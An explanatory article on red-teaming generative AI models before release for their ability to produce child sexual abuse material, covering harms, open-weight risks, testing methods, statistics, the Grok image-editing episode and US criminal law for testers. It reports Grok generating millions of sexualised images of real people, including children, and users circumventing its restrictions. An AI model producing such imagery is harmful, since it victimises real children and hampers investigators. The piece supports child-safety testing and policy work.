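# Testing generative AI models before release for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material

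## What AI-generated child sexual abuse material is and what testing for it means

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images, video or other material that sexually depicts or exploits a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, an AI system that produces new images, video, audio or text from patterns it learned in training. The child shown may be real and recognisable, or may not exist. Many developers have promised, most prominently in industry principles from 2024, to test whether their models can produce CSAM before releasing them and to keep testing afterwards. Laws against CSAM also apply to the people who do this testing.

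What counts as CSAM depends on the country. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds child-protection technology, sets out the industry principles in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). The document defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. A lewd image, or one that focuses on the genitals, qualifies even if it shows no sexual activity. British law treats an AI image as a photograph if it is indistinguishable from one, while cartoons and obvious computer renderings come under a separate ban on "prohibited" images. Some European Union member states do not outlaw AI-generated abuse images at all, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to get it removed, and it has legal permission to view and keep such images.

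Some statutes still use the phrase "child pornography". Child-protection bodies avoid it because such terms shift blame onto children, according to the anti-exploitation network ECPAT.

### Who is harmed

In the most direct case, someone uses software to sexualise an ordinary picture of a real child they know or have found online. The child may never have been abused before. Classmates and relatives can recognise the face, and a blackmailer can use the picture. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudifying" apps, and 11 boys were involved in making or circulating the images.

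Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a helpline that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the counselling service Childline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal in 268 of those reports, compared with 221 in all of 2025. The figures rely on the child's belief that an image is fake, and they include ordinary photo editing as well as AI, so they suggest that faked images are a growing problem but don't show exactly what share involves AI.

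Survivors whose abuse was photographed face a different harm. The IWF's analysts know one of them as "Olivia". Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the pictures spread widely. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have adapted models to her likeness and give them away free, so people can keep making new images of abuse that never took place. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors of such imagery said they constantly feared that someone who had seen it would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates today's generators, but it is still relevant because it measures how circulation affects survivors, and AI adds to the images in circulation.

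People dispute the harm of wholly synthetic images, which show no identifiable child. Some have suggested that such images could be a safe substitute for CSAM depicting real children. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, warn that the material may instead desensitise users, lower the barriers to offending and weaken the restraint of people with a sexual interest in children. The data are limited. The IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. But these are anonymous self-reports from users of CSAM on the dark web, they concern CSAM of every kind, and they can't establish causation. The IWF also knows of no evidence for the substitution theory, and it is hard to see how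 anyone could ethically run an experiment to settle the question.

A stronger objection to synthetic images is that they can harm children who do not appear in them, by making real victims harder to find. Police and specialist analysts search abuse images for clues to who a child is and where to find them. Thorn compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack, and every convincing synthetic image adds to the material they must search. IWF experts can sometimes tell that an image is artificial only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened. That method does not work for a child nobody has identified yet. Investigators may spend days looking for a child who does not exist or, worse, dismiss a real photograph as a fake.

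Text can do harm without an image. Thorn uses a wider term, child sexual exploitation material, for material that includes messages written to groom a child (to win the child's trust in preparation for abuse), sexual extortion threats, advertisements for CSAM and writing that promotes sexual interest in children. A language model can produce grooming messages and threats in bulk, and the victim is the child who receives them. It can also give advice to an abuser. Tests that cover only images will miss these harms.

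### Hosted models, open-weight models and fine-tuning

An image generator learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model can turn a written request into a picture that fits. The model learns which shapes, textures and objects go with which words, and it combines them to make each new picture rather than looking up stored photographs. A model that has learned about children and, separately, about adult sexual content may therefore be able to combine the two without having been trained on any abuse images. Researchers call this ability compositionality.

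A developer's options for dealing with that depend heavily on how it releases the model. A hosted model stays on a company's servers and users reach it over the internet, so the company can refuse a request, scan a picture before delivering it, keep logs, close accounts or replace the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download (many writers call this "open source", though that term strictly refers to the code). Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer has none of those controls over that copy and cannot recall it. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, so the same model may reach some users through several filters and others without any.

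The IWF finds that offenders mostly use models they run themselves. It also cites an estimate that open models trail commercial hosted models by several months and that the gap is narrowing. If that holds for image and video generators, an ability that testers find in a hosted system this year may soon be available in open models without safeguards.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A design studio might fine-tune an image model on its house style. Offenders fine-tune models on abuse images, or on pictures of one child. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. A clean test result for the model as released is therefore weak evidence about the versions other people will make from it.

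### What red-teaming can test

Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as a hostile user would, to find failures before real offenders do. It can be informal, with a few inventive people trying whatever they think of. This helps uncover failures nobody had anticipated, but it is a poor way to compare the safety of different versions of a model. For that, developers need structured stress-testing, with a fixed scope, repeatable tests and recorded measures.

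A tester also has to decide whether to attack the model alone, its filters or the finished product. Testing the model alone means switching every filter off. Developers usually add some filters that check the user's request before the model sees it, and others that check the model's output before the user sees it. Testers commonly score a filter on recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. They need both measures because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless. The finished product also includes editing tools, upload functions, account rules and reporting buttons. It can fail even if each component passed its own test, for instance because a team added a feature after the developer had tuned the filters.

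Results from one layer don't carry over to another. If a finished product refuses every bad request in a test, the tester still doesn't know whether the underlying model could have complied. That result may be good enough for a service that will only ever run on the company's servers. It is nearly useless if the company plans to publish the weights, because people who download the model can run it without the filters.

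### How much of it there is

Most of the public figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), and they are easy to misread because the charity counts several different things. A "report" is a web page on which analysts confirmed at least one illegal image or video, and it may hold hundreds. Reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025, according to the IWF's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Over the same period, the number of images and videos on those pages fell from 6,459 to 5,560, according to the notes to the British government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The share of these images and videos in Category A, the most severe class in British practice, rose from 41% to 56%.

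| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos | Images and videos together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2024 | 199 | – | – | 6,459 |
| January–October 2025 | 426 | – | – | 5,560 |
| All of 2024 | 193 | about 6,990 | 13 | about 7,010 |
| All of 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 |
| January–June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – | – |

The full-year rows come mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2024 figures are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the 2025 figures from its two-year total of 15,036. The number of reports for all of 2024 is lower than the number for ten months of that year, presumably because the annual series includes only realistic imagery.

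The newest figure is for the first half of 2026, when the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026). That is 40% more than in all of 2025, for which *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a total of 4,512, slightly below the IWF's annual figure. The comparison is correct but makes the growth look somewhat larger than the longer trend, because it covers only still images and 2025 was a low year for those. Analysts found about a third fewer stills in 2025 than in 2024, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The total for the first half of 2026 is just below that for all of 2024, so the pace has still risen by roughly 80% over the average half-year of 2024.

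None of this measures how much of the material exists. The IWF says that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It cannot see models and images that are on private devices or passing through encrypted networks. Analysts may also miss convincing fakes, since they label an item as AI-generated on grounds such as visible mistakes in the picture or a victim's own statement, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). All of these gaps push the count below the true amount. The number of images also does not equal the number of children, because some creators make large sets showing the same child. In 2025, AI-generated images were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF acted on.

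American figures show that a count can also overstate how much abuse material people are making with AI. The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), takes reports from the public and from technology companies. It received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, all concerning suspected CSAM in data collected to train AI models. Bloomberg reported that automatic scans had matched files in the training data to a database of known abuse images of real victims. A little over 7,000 of the 2025 reports, about one in 200, concerned users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material.

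### Why a direct test is a legal problem

A red-teamer usually proves that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. To test whether a chatbot will write malicious software, for example, a red-teamer gets it to write some, records the result and deletes the file. When the test is for child sexual abuse material, the output that would prove the failure is itself illegal. In November 2025, the IWF said that testers in Britain who inadvertently created criminal imagery while checking a model would commit an offence. The British government, which proposed a change in the law the same day, went further and said criminal liability meant that developers "can't carry out safety testing on AI models".

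Thorn is less categorical. It warns that trying to generate such material may break local law and tells companies to consult lawyers, but it maintains that they can red-team within legal limits. Part of the difference depends on which part of the system is being tested. A developer can test a request filter with the image generator disconnected, so that no image is produced. When the test is whether the model itself can make such an image, the tester cannot know in advance which attempt will work, and an attempt that shows the model is dangerous may also leave the tester in possession of an illegal image.

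## The case for testing before release and continuing afterwards

In April 2024, ten companies publicly agreed to test their generative models for the ability to produce CSAM: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined them in July (Thorn, 2024). Thorn had written the Safety by Design principles behind the agreement with some of the companies and with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people who work on responsible technology. "Safety by design" means looking for possible harms while building a product, instead of adding protections after someone has been hurt. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) emphasizes getting ahead of the problem and notes that fake sexual images were already circulating in American schools.

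The principles apply both before and after a model's release. During development, a company tests what the model can produce and uses the findings in further training. Before hosting its own model, it assesses the model again, for example by red-teaming or by giving a small group of users access first. After release, it studies how people misuse the service and keeps its protections up to date. The commitments are voluntary, and the testing has to stay "within the bounds of law". Companies can add to them, and Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a promise to work with law-enforcement agencies, where possible, so that the company can test models legally.

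### The argument and its premises

Thorn's main reason for testing is that "bad actors will do so regardless". Spelled out in full, the argument rests on four claims:

1. Offenders will probe a released model whether or not its developer did.
2. A developer cannot infer a model's abilities from its intended use.
3. By the time anyone finds a harmful failure in a released model, the harm has already happened.
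4. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

If these claims are true, a developer that skips the test will still learn what its model can do, but later and from how offenders use it.

The claim about offenders is the easiest to defend. The fine-tuned models that the IWF found on the dark web show that some people are willing to make the effort. But a developer's testers may still miss what offenders find, because there are far fewer testers. If a model fails on a share *p* of hostile attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means about 600 attempts for a failure that occurs once in 200, and about three million for one that occurs once in a million. Most test teams can't make three million attempts, though users of a popular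 service may make that many requests in a week. Skilled testers can find failures in fewer attempts by looking where they expect trouble, but so can offenders. Testing before release is therefore good at catching common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones, which is a strong reason to keep testing and monitoring afterwards.

Intended use is a poor guide to ability because models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model built for advertising or family photographs may have learned enough to make abusive material its developer never wanted. Thorn also warns that a model can produce abusive content in response to an innocuous request. Inspecting the training data doesn't replace testing the model. Thorn recommends keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content when training open models, but filters miss things, so the developer still has to check whether the model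 lacks the ability. Intended use is a better guide when it suggests high risk. A company that advertises that its image generator will make sexual content doesn't need a test to know that the risk is high.

Harm found after release has already happened, so the important questions are how much occurs before the developer notices and how much of it anyone can undo. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove a non-consensual intimate image after the person shown reports it. That helps, but other people may have copied the image by then. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, said that victims she and her colleagues spoke to had missed school and feared that the pictures would follow them into college and job applications.

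Releasing a product in phases reduces this harm but doesn't eliminate it, because someone in the first group still has to encounter the failure. Thorn's paper rates phased release as "incremental" and red-teaming as "significant", but these ratings are estimates of expected impact, not measurements.

The claim about recall applies only to open-weight models. According to Pfefferkorn, developers of nudifying apps mostly build them on top of an open image model, so shutting down one app leaves the model available for the next. A platform that hosts such a model can stop offering the file. Thorn recommends that platforms take down models that fail a late assessment and, if nobody can fix them, offer them only through a hosted service with filters. This prevents new downloads from that platform but does not remove existing copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct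 mistakes more easily, so the case for testing before release is somewhat weaker there. The case is strongest for open-weight models, but a clean test result is also least informative for them because others can fine-tune them later.

Even if all four claims are granted, the argument also assumes that the developer will delay, change or cancel a release because of what it finds. Testing does nothing for children if the company finds a serious failure and releases the model anyway. Thorn's guidance tells developers not to host a model until they have mitigated the problems they discover.

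Testing also carries risks for the people and companies that do it. Thorn warns that testers risk long-term trauma from exposure to abuse material, and recommends psychological support for them. Pfefferkorn reports that fear of prosecution discourages both companies and individual employees from testing. These risks matter a great deal in deciding who should test and how. They are a weaker reason not to test at all, since analysts, police and victims bear the consequences of failures that testers miss.

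### What "structured, scalable and consistent" testing requires

The signatories promised stress-testing that is "structured, scalable and consistent". This wording addresses a problem that critics of AI red-teaming described in 2024, when they complained that companies used the term too loosely, for exercises with very different aims and methods. A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model while telling the public almost nothing about the testing. Thorn doesn't define the three adjectives individually, but its detailed guidance suggests what each should mean in practice.

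A structured test starts with a written scope that states which harms the testers will look for in both text and images, which part of the system they will attack, in which languages, and what counts as a failure. Thorn also wants written procedures for reporting and preserving illegal material, and training for the staff who follow them. A one-off exercise can start without any of this and may still find a serious failure, but if it finds nothing, nobody can tell afterwards what the testers forgot to try.

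Scalability means that testing can keep up with the number of models and versions. A developer may train many versions before releasing one, and a platform that hosts other people's models may receive more than its staff can examine by hand. Automated tests can run the same large set of requests on each model. Thorn accepts that some platforms cannot yet assess every model directly. It suggests that they require developers to complete a child-safety section in the model card, a short document that describes the model, and use that section to decide whether to host it. This is better than no check, but it relies on the developer's own account.

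Testing each version of a model with the same requests makes the results comparable. Thorn's standard is that if a request produced abusive content from one version, the next version should be less able to produce it in response to the same request. If one version fails on 12 of 1,000 test requests and the next fails on 3 of the same 1,000, the developer has evidence of improvement on those requests. If the second test used new requests, the lower number might only mean that they were easier.

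A developer can train a model to handle the requests in a fixed set without making it much safer against other requests. Thorn lists known requests and new ones as options. Using both would be better, with a fixed set to compare versions and a changing set to look for failures that nobody has recorded yet.

Testing terms have become more precise since the complaints of 2024. Thorn's guidance distinguishes red-teaming, which looks for flaws, from a safety assessment, which checks a model against criteria set in advance. Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has also required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content on their services, regardless of any promises they have made. However, a platform could complete this assessment on paper without anybody testing a model. The industry principles let each company choose how often to test, whether to bring in outsiders and how much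 to automate, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different programmes.

### When to test again

A test result describes one model with one set of filters, in one product, on one date. Thorn says that developers should test throughout development, and again when an update measurably increases a model's abilities in risky areas. But somebody has to measure those abilities to know that they have increased, so it is more practical to tie a new round of testing to events that a product team can anticipate, or at least cannot overlook.

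| Event | Why the earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new model version | The model may combine concepts better, and retraining may undo an earlier fix |
| Image upload or editing | Users can now supply a photograph of a real child, while earlier tests may have covered only written requests |
| A new modality, such as video or voice | Filters built for text or still images may not work on it |
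| Looser rules on adult content | Requests that the filters used to block now reach the model |
| A new language | Filters may miss in one language what they catch in another |
| Launch inside another product | The new product may have different filters and a much larger audience |
| A newly observed form of misuse | Users have found something that the test set did not include |

Thorn's guidance mentions new features and languages, and the other rows follow from how these systems work. Not every event needs a full round of testing. A developer could rerun its fixed set automatically after each minor change and reserve slower human testing for major ones.

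A company has to look for new forms of misuse to notice them. It can learn from user reports, and a hosted service can also examine the requests its filters block. Stability AI has committed to gathering publicly available information on how people abuse its models. Developers of open-weight models depend heavily on this kind of information because they don't see what people do with downloaded copies. Thorn also recommends going back to models that a platform began hosting before anyone had assessed them, so the lack of a test record should be enough reason to test an old model.

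### The Grok episode

Image editing by Grok on the social network X became the best-documented example of what can follow a product change. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X at the time. X users could address Grok's public account, which posted its answers publicly, including pictures. xAI was not among the companies that Thorn listed as adopting the principles.

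xAI had already relaxed its rules on sexual content. Grok had a "Spicy Mode", and an update to its standing instructions in autumn 2025 removed restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, according to Hendrix, who cites reporting in The Atlantic. In December, xAI integrated its image-editing tools, according to heise online's *Media report*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

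On 28 December 2025, Grok generated and posted an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. An apology in Grok's name circulated, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it and that xAI itself said nothing for days. Interest surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Reuters journalists watched X for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in photographs into bikinis, and Grok complied with about one in five.

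*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), provides the best counts. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to identify sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

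The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, instead took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and judged about 65% of them to be sexualised, including 101 images of children. It scaled these figures up to the total to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. Because the sample had only 101 images of children, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

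The Center's estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, many of which would fall outside legal definitions of CSAM, so it is not a count of CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images as CSAM, which goes further than the sample supports. But both analyses used data from X, so they left out whatever users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

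X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, which cut the number of images sharply. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok from Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the block didn't cover every way of reaching the tool. On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after the American child-advocacy group tested its app, website and X account. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

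### How regulators responded

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began looking into the images within days. The American response was limited at first, and Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, described the federal government in mid-February as largely standing aside. French authorities acted more forcefully, searching X's Paris offices on 3 February.

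Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, which bears directly on retesting, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

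Ofcom's investigation concerns X as a place where people share images. Ofcom concluded that existing law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok as a standalone tool, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. The British duty to reassess risk therefore applied to this change only because Grok was part of a social network. A company could launch the same editing feature in a separate app without triggering the duty.

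The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual risk reports under that law, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. The reports covered the protection of minors mostly in terms of checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. The Commission's case was still open in early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on AI nudifying tools took effect.

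### Whether testing would have prevented it

It is unclear whether xAI tested the editing tools for this kind of misuse before releasing them. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Months before the surge, a Business Insider investigation reported that workers training Grok had seen many requests for AI-generated CSAM.

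xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with several dozen at competitors. Some of its safety staff left in the weeks before the surge, and Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok, a source told CNN. A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* said that the company had little or no safety review left beyond the basics. Much of this comes from anonymous insiders, some of whom may have grievances, but the accounts from different outlets fit together.

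On this evidence, the episode looks more like a failure to act on a known risk than a failure to discover a hidden one. Managers had heard the warning, and the company had loosened its rules on sexual content, so it had good reason to expect misuse of a tool for editing photographs of strangers. The speed of the response also supports this view, since X reduced the flood of images within about a week of its start by limiting who could use the feature, which it could have done at launch.

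A test would also have given a clear result. In the Center's sample, about one image in 200 was a sexualised image of a child, so 600 outputs from similar traffic would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The underlying fault was that the tool sexualised photographs of real people on a huge scale. Testers could have found this without generating sexualised images of children, by using photographs of consenting adult volunteers. This test would not have shown whether the tool treated children differently, but the result should have been enough to stop the launch.

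Blocking unwanted content is difficult even for a platform acting in good faith, and users keep inventing ways around safeguards, as Pfefferkorn told PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. The images that Reuters obtained after X announced its restrictions may reflect that difficulty, or X may not have checked that the restrictions worked. Either way, the images are a good reason to test again after a fix, through every route by which users can reach the model.

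It is harder to say whether a test result would have changed the managers' minds. A warning that people could misuse a tool is easy to dismiss, because the same warning applies to almost any tool. A measured failure rate is harder to dismiss, and regulators can demand the record of it. X would have found it difficult to rate CSAM a low risk if its own records had shown Grok undressing volunteers in images on request. But a company that expects an unwelcome result has a reason not to run the test.

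## How criminal law applies to testers

An engineer at an American company who switches off the filters on an unreleased image model and asks it for a sexual image of a child may be committing a crime, even if the purpose is to test whether the model would comply and the engineer plans to delete the result without showing it to anyone outside the company. The main offences depend on what a person knowingly did, whatever the reason. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a radio journalist who had exchanged abuse images online and said he was researching a story. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a tester, but a company's lawyers can't promise an employee that in advance.

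### What American law prohibits

Federal law reaches AI-generated CSAM by two routes, as explained by Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. One is a child pornography statute, section 2252A of the federal criminal code. It bans knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing "child pornography", which the code defines as:

- an image whose production involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct
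- a computer-generated image that an ordinary viewer would take to show a real minor doing so
- an image created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be doing so

The other route is section 1466A, an obscenity statute. It bans producing, receiving, distributing or possessing a picture of any kind that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The minor doesn't have to exist. Courts judge obscenity by the test in *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, a shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

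The "scientific value" part of the Miller test probably gives a tester little protection, because the test concerns the value of the picture itself, and making a picture during an experiment doesn't add much to that value.

Prosecutors long preferred section 2252A because it doesn't require them to prove obscenity. Pfefferkorn counted 7,475 court decisions citing it by December 2023, compared with 138 citing section 1466A. She expected AI to change that preference, because it may now be easier to prove that a picture is obscene than that the child in it is real.

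### Why a real child makes a difference

The two routes exist because of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 1996, Congress had banned any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not it was obscene. The Supreme Court struck down the words "appears to be" under the First Amendment.

The Court had allowed states to ban CSAM in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) even if it was not obscene. It reasoned that making the material involves abusing a child, circulating it prolongs the harm to that child, and selling it gives people a motive to make more. In *Ashcroft*, it held that those reasons didn't apply to pictures made without any child. The government also argued that abusers could use virtual images to groom children, and that the images encouraged people to offend, sustained the market for real CSAM, and made it harder to prove that a real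 photograph was real.

The Court rejected all four arguments. The government couldn't ban speech fit for adults because a child might see it, and it had shown only a remote link between the images and any later abuse. The Court found the market argument implausible, since few producers would risk prison for abusing a child if a fake sold equally well. On the problem of proof, it held that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. That last answer has held up least well, because investigators now spend days looking for children who turn out to be synthetic, which they weren't yet doing in 2002.

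Nobody in the case had challenged the ban on altered pictures of real children, and the Court remarked that these pictures "implicate the interests of real children". Most federal appeals courts to consider the question since then have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect such pictures, because they harm the child's reputation, privacy and emotional health even if no abuse took place. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in part, but it still upheld a conviction for distributing such an image.

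A tester who merely possesses an altered image risks conviction under section 2252A, although Pfefferkorn reads the section as not covering this. The possession offence uses the general definition of child pornography, which includes altered images, and the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing such images in *United States v. Mecham* (2020).

Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and added section 1466A as a fallback in case courts struck down the new wording too. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see how the new words differ from the old, and as of early 2024 she knew of no court opinion on whether they are constitutional. She expects courts to protect a realistic image if it isn't obscene, shows no identifiable child and came from a model trained without abuse photographs.

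Few images that matter to a tester will meet all of those conditions. Most sexually explicit pictures of children are obscene under the Miller test, and courts have described only narrow exceptions, such as inoffensive depictions of older-looking teenagers. Asking for a cartoon instead of a photograph doesn't avoid the problem. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a man convicted under section 1466A over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer.

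The legal categories also depend on facts that a tester may be unable to check. An invented face may resemble a real child in the training data. Pfefferkorn thinks that abuse photographs in that data would probably make the model's output unprotected, but an outside tester usually can't inspect the data for them. These distinctions are much less useful to a tester deciding whether to run the next request than to a defence lawyer afterwards.

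### The acts of a test

A request sent only to a filter can't produce a picture, but if the image generator is connected, the same request may be an attempt to produce one. Section 1466A covers attempts, and the Justice Department charged both attempted and completed production in the Anderegg case, discussed below. An attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. A tester who sends one request and expects a refusal can plausibly deny having that intent.

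That denial becomes less credible as the test gets better at finding failures. Catching a rare failure can take hundreds of attempts, and a tester who plans them has designed a procedure to produce at least one illegal image. The purpose is still to prevent abuse, but the tester would have difficulty claiming that the image was unexpected.

If the model generates the requested image, the tester may have produced an obscene depiction under section 1466A, an offence that carries between five and twenty years in prison. Announcing Anderegg's arrest in 2024, a Justice Department official said that "using AI to produce sexually explicit depictions of children is illegal", and made no exception for motive. A press statement isn't law, but this one is unlikely to reassure an employee. If the model runs on someone else's server, the tester also receives the image over the internet, and receipt is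 an offence under both statutes.

In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit read section 1466A as covering only knowing receipt, so it presumably doesn't apply to a picture that arrives in a pop-up or an unsolicited email, according to Stanford CIS, a university law centre. By the same reasoning, a tester whose harmless request unexpectedly returned an abusive image would have a good argument against a charge of producing or receiving it. The tester's liability would depend more on what they did with the image next.

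Viewing the images can itself be an offence, because section 2252A covers accessing child pornography with intent to view it. This affects the people who score a model's outputs as well as those who write the requests. A company could have software score the images so that no employee sees them, but the images would still exist on the company's machines.

Storing the images a test generates is possession, which carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the child shown is under twelve. Testing also creates copies in places that are easy to overlook, such as logs, caches and nightly backups. Staff who know about those copies may also be in possession of them.

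Sending an image to a colleague is potentially a more serious offence than keeping it. Distribution carries a minimum sentence of five years under section 2252A, whereas a first offence of possession has no minimum. Neither statute has an exception for sending an image to a colleague in the same company, or for an outside evaluator who wants to show the developer what went wrong. A tester who attaches the faulty output to a bug report, which is good practice in ordinary software testing, could therefore be committing the more serious offence.

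Tests of text carry less risk because both statutes concern visual depictions. But general obscenity law can apply to words alone, and some of Whorley's convictions were for emails describing the sexual abuse of children.

### Defences and the duty to report

Congress wrote two kinds of defence into these statutes, and neither fits testers well. One protects a person who possessed fewer than three illegal images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each image or reported the matter to a law-enforcement agency and gave it access to the images. The person must not have kept a copy or let anyone outside law enforcement see one.

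This defence suits someone who finds an image by accident. Testers would lose it once a model produced a third illegal image, or as soon as they showed the evidence to a supervisor. It also applies only to possession, not to production, receipt or distribution.

The other defence, in section 2252A, is that nobody used an actual minor to produce the material. It could cover a wholly synthetic image, but the defendant has to prove it, which may be impossible without knowing what was in the training data. The defence isn't available when the image shows an identifiable child. It also doesn't apply to section 1466A, under which prosecutors can charge the same image as obscene.

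Federal law requires providers of online services to report apparent CSAM offences to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know of them, but doesn't require them to search for such offences. The duty covers section 2252A but not section 1466A, so a provider must report a picture that looks like a photograph of a real child but need not report an obscene cartoon. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires a provider to preserve what it reported for a year, up from 90 days, and raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report to $850,000 for the largest services.

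Providers rarely try to work out whether a realistic image is synthetic. According to Pfefferkorn, this is because front-line moderators lack the expertise to tell, failing to report a real photograph risks heavy penalties, and reporting something that turns out to be lawful carries almost no legal risk. A company that applied the same caution to its own tests would report every realistic abuse image its model produced to NCMEC.

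A provider that reported an image generated in its own testing would be reporting its own employee. The law protects providers and their staff from liability for reporting and preserving such material, except in cases of misconduct, but not for making it. It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers output from a model that no customer has used, since Congress wrote it with users' files and messages in mind. An independent researcher who doesn't run an online service has no duty to report and none of the protection that comes with it.

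The possession defence is easier to use if the image is destroyed quickly, but a provider that has reported an image must keep it. A company needs to decide which course to follow before the first test, because an engineer who deletes the file on instinct may destroy something the company was supposed to preserve.

### United States v. Anderegg

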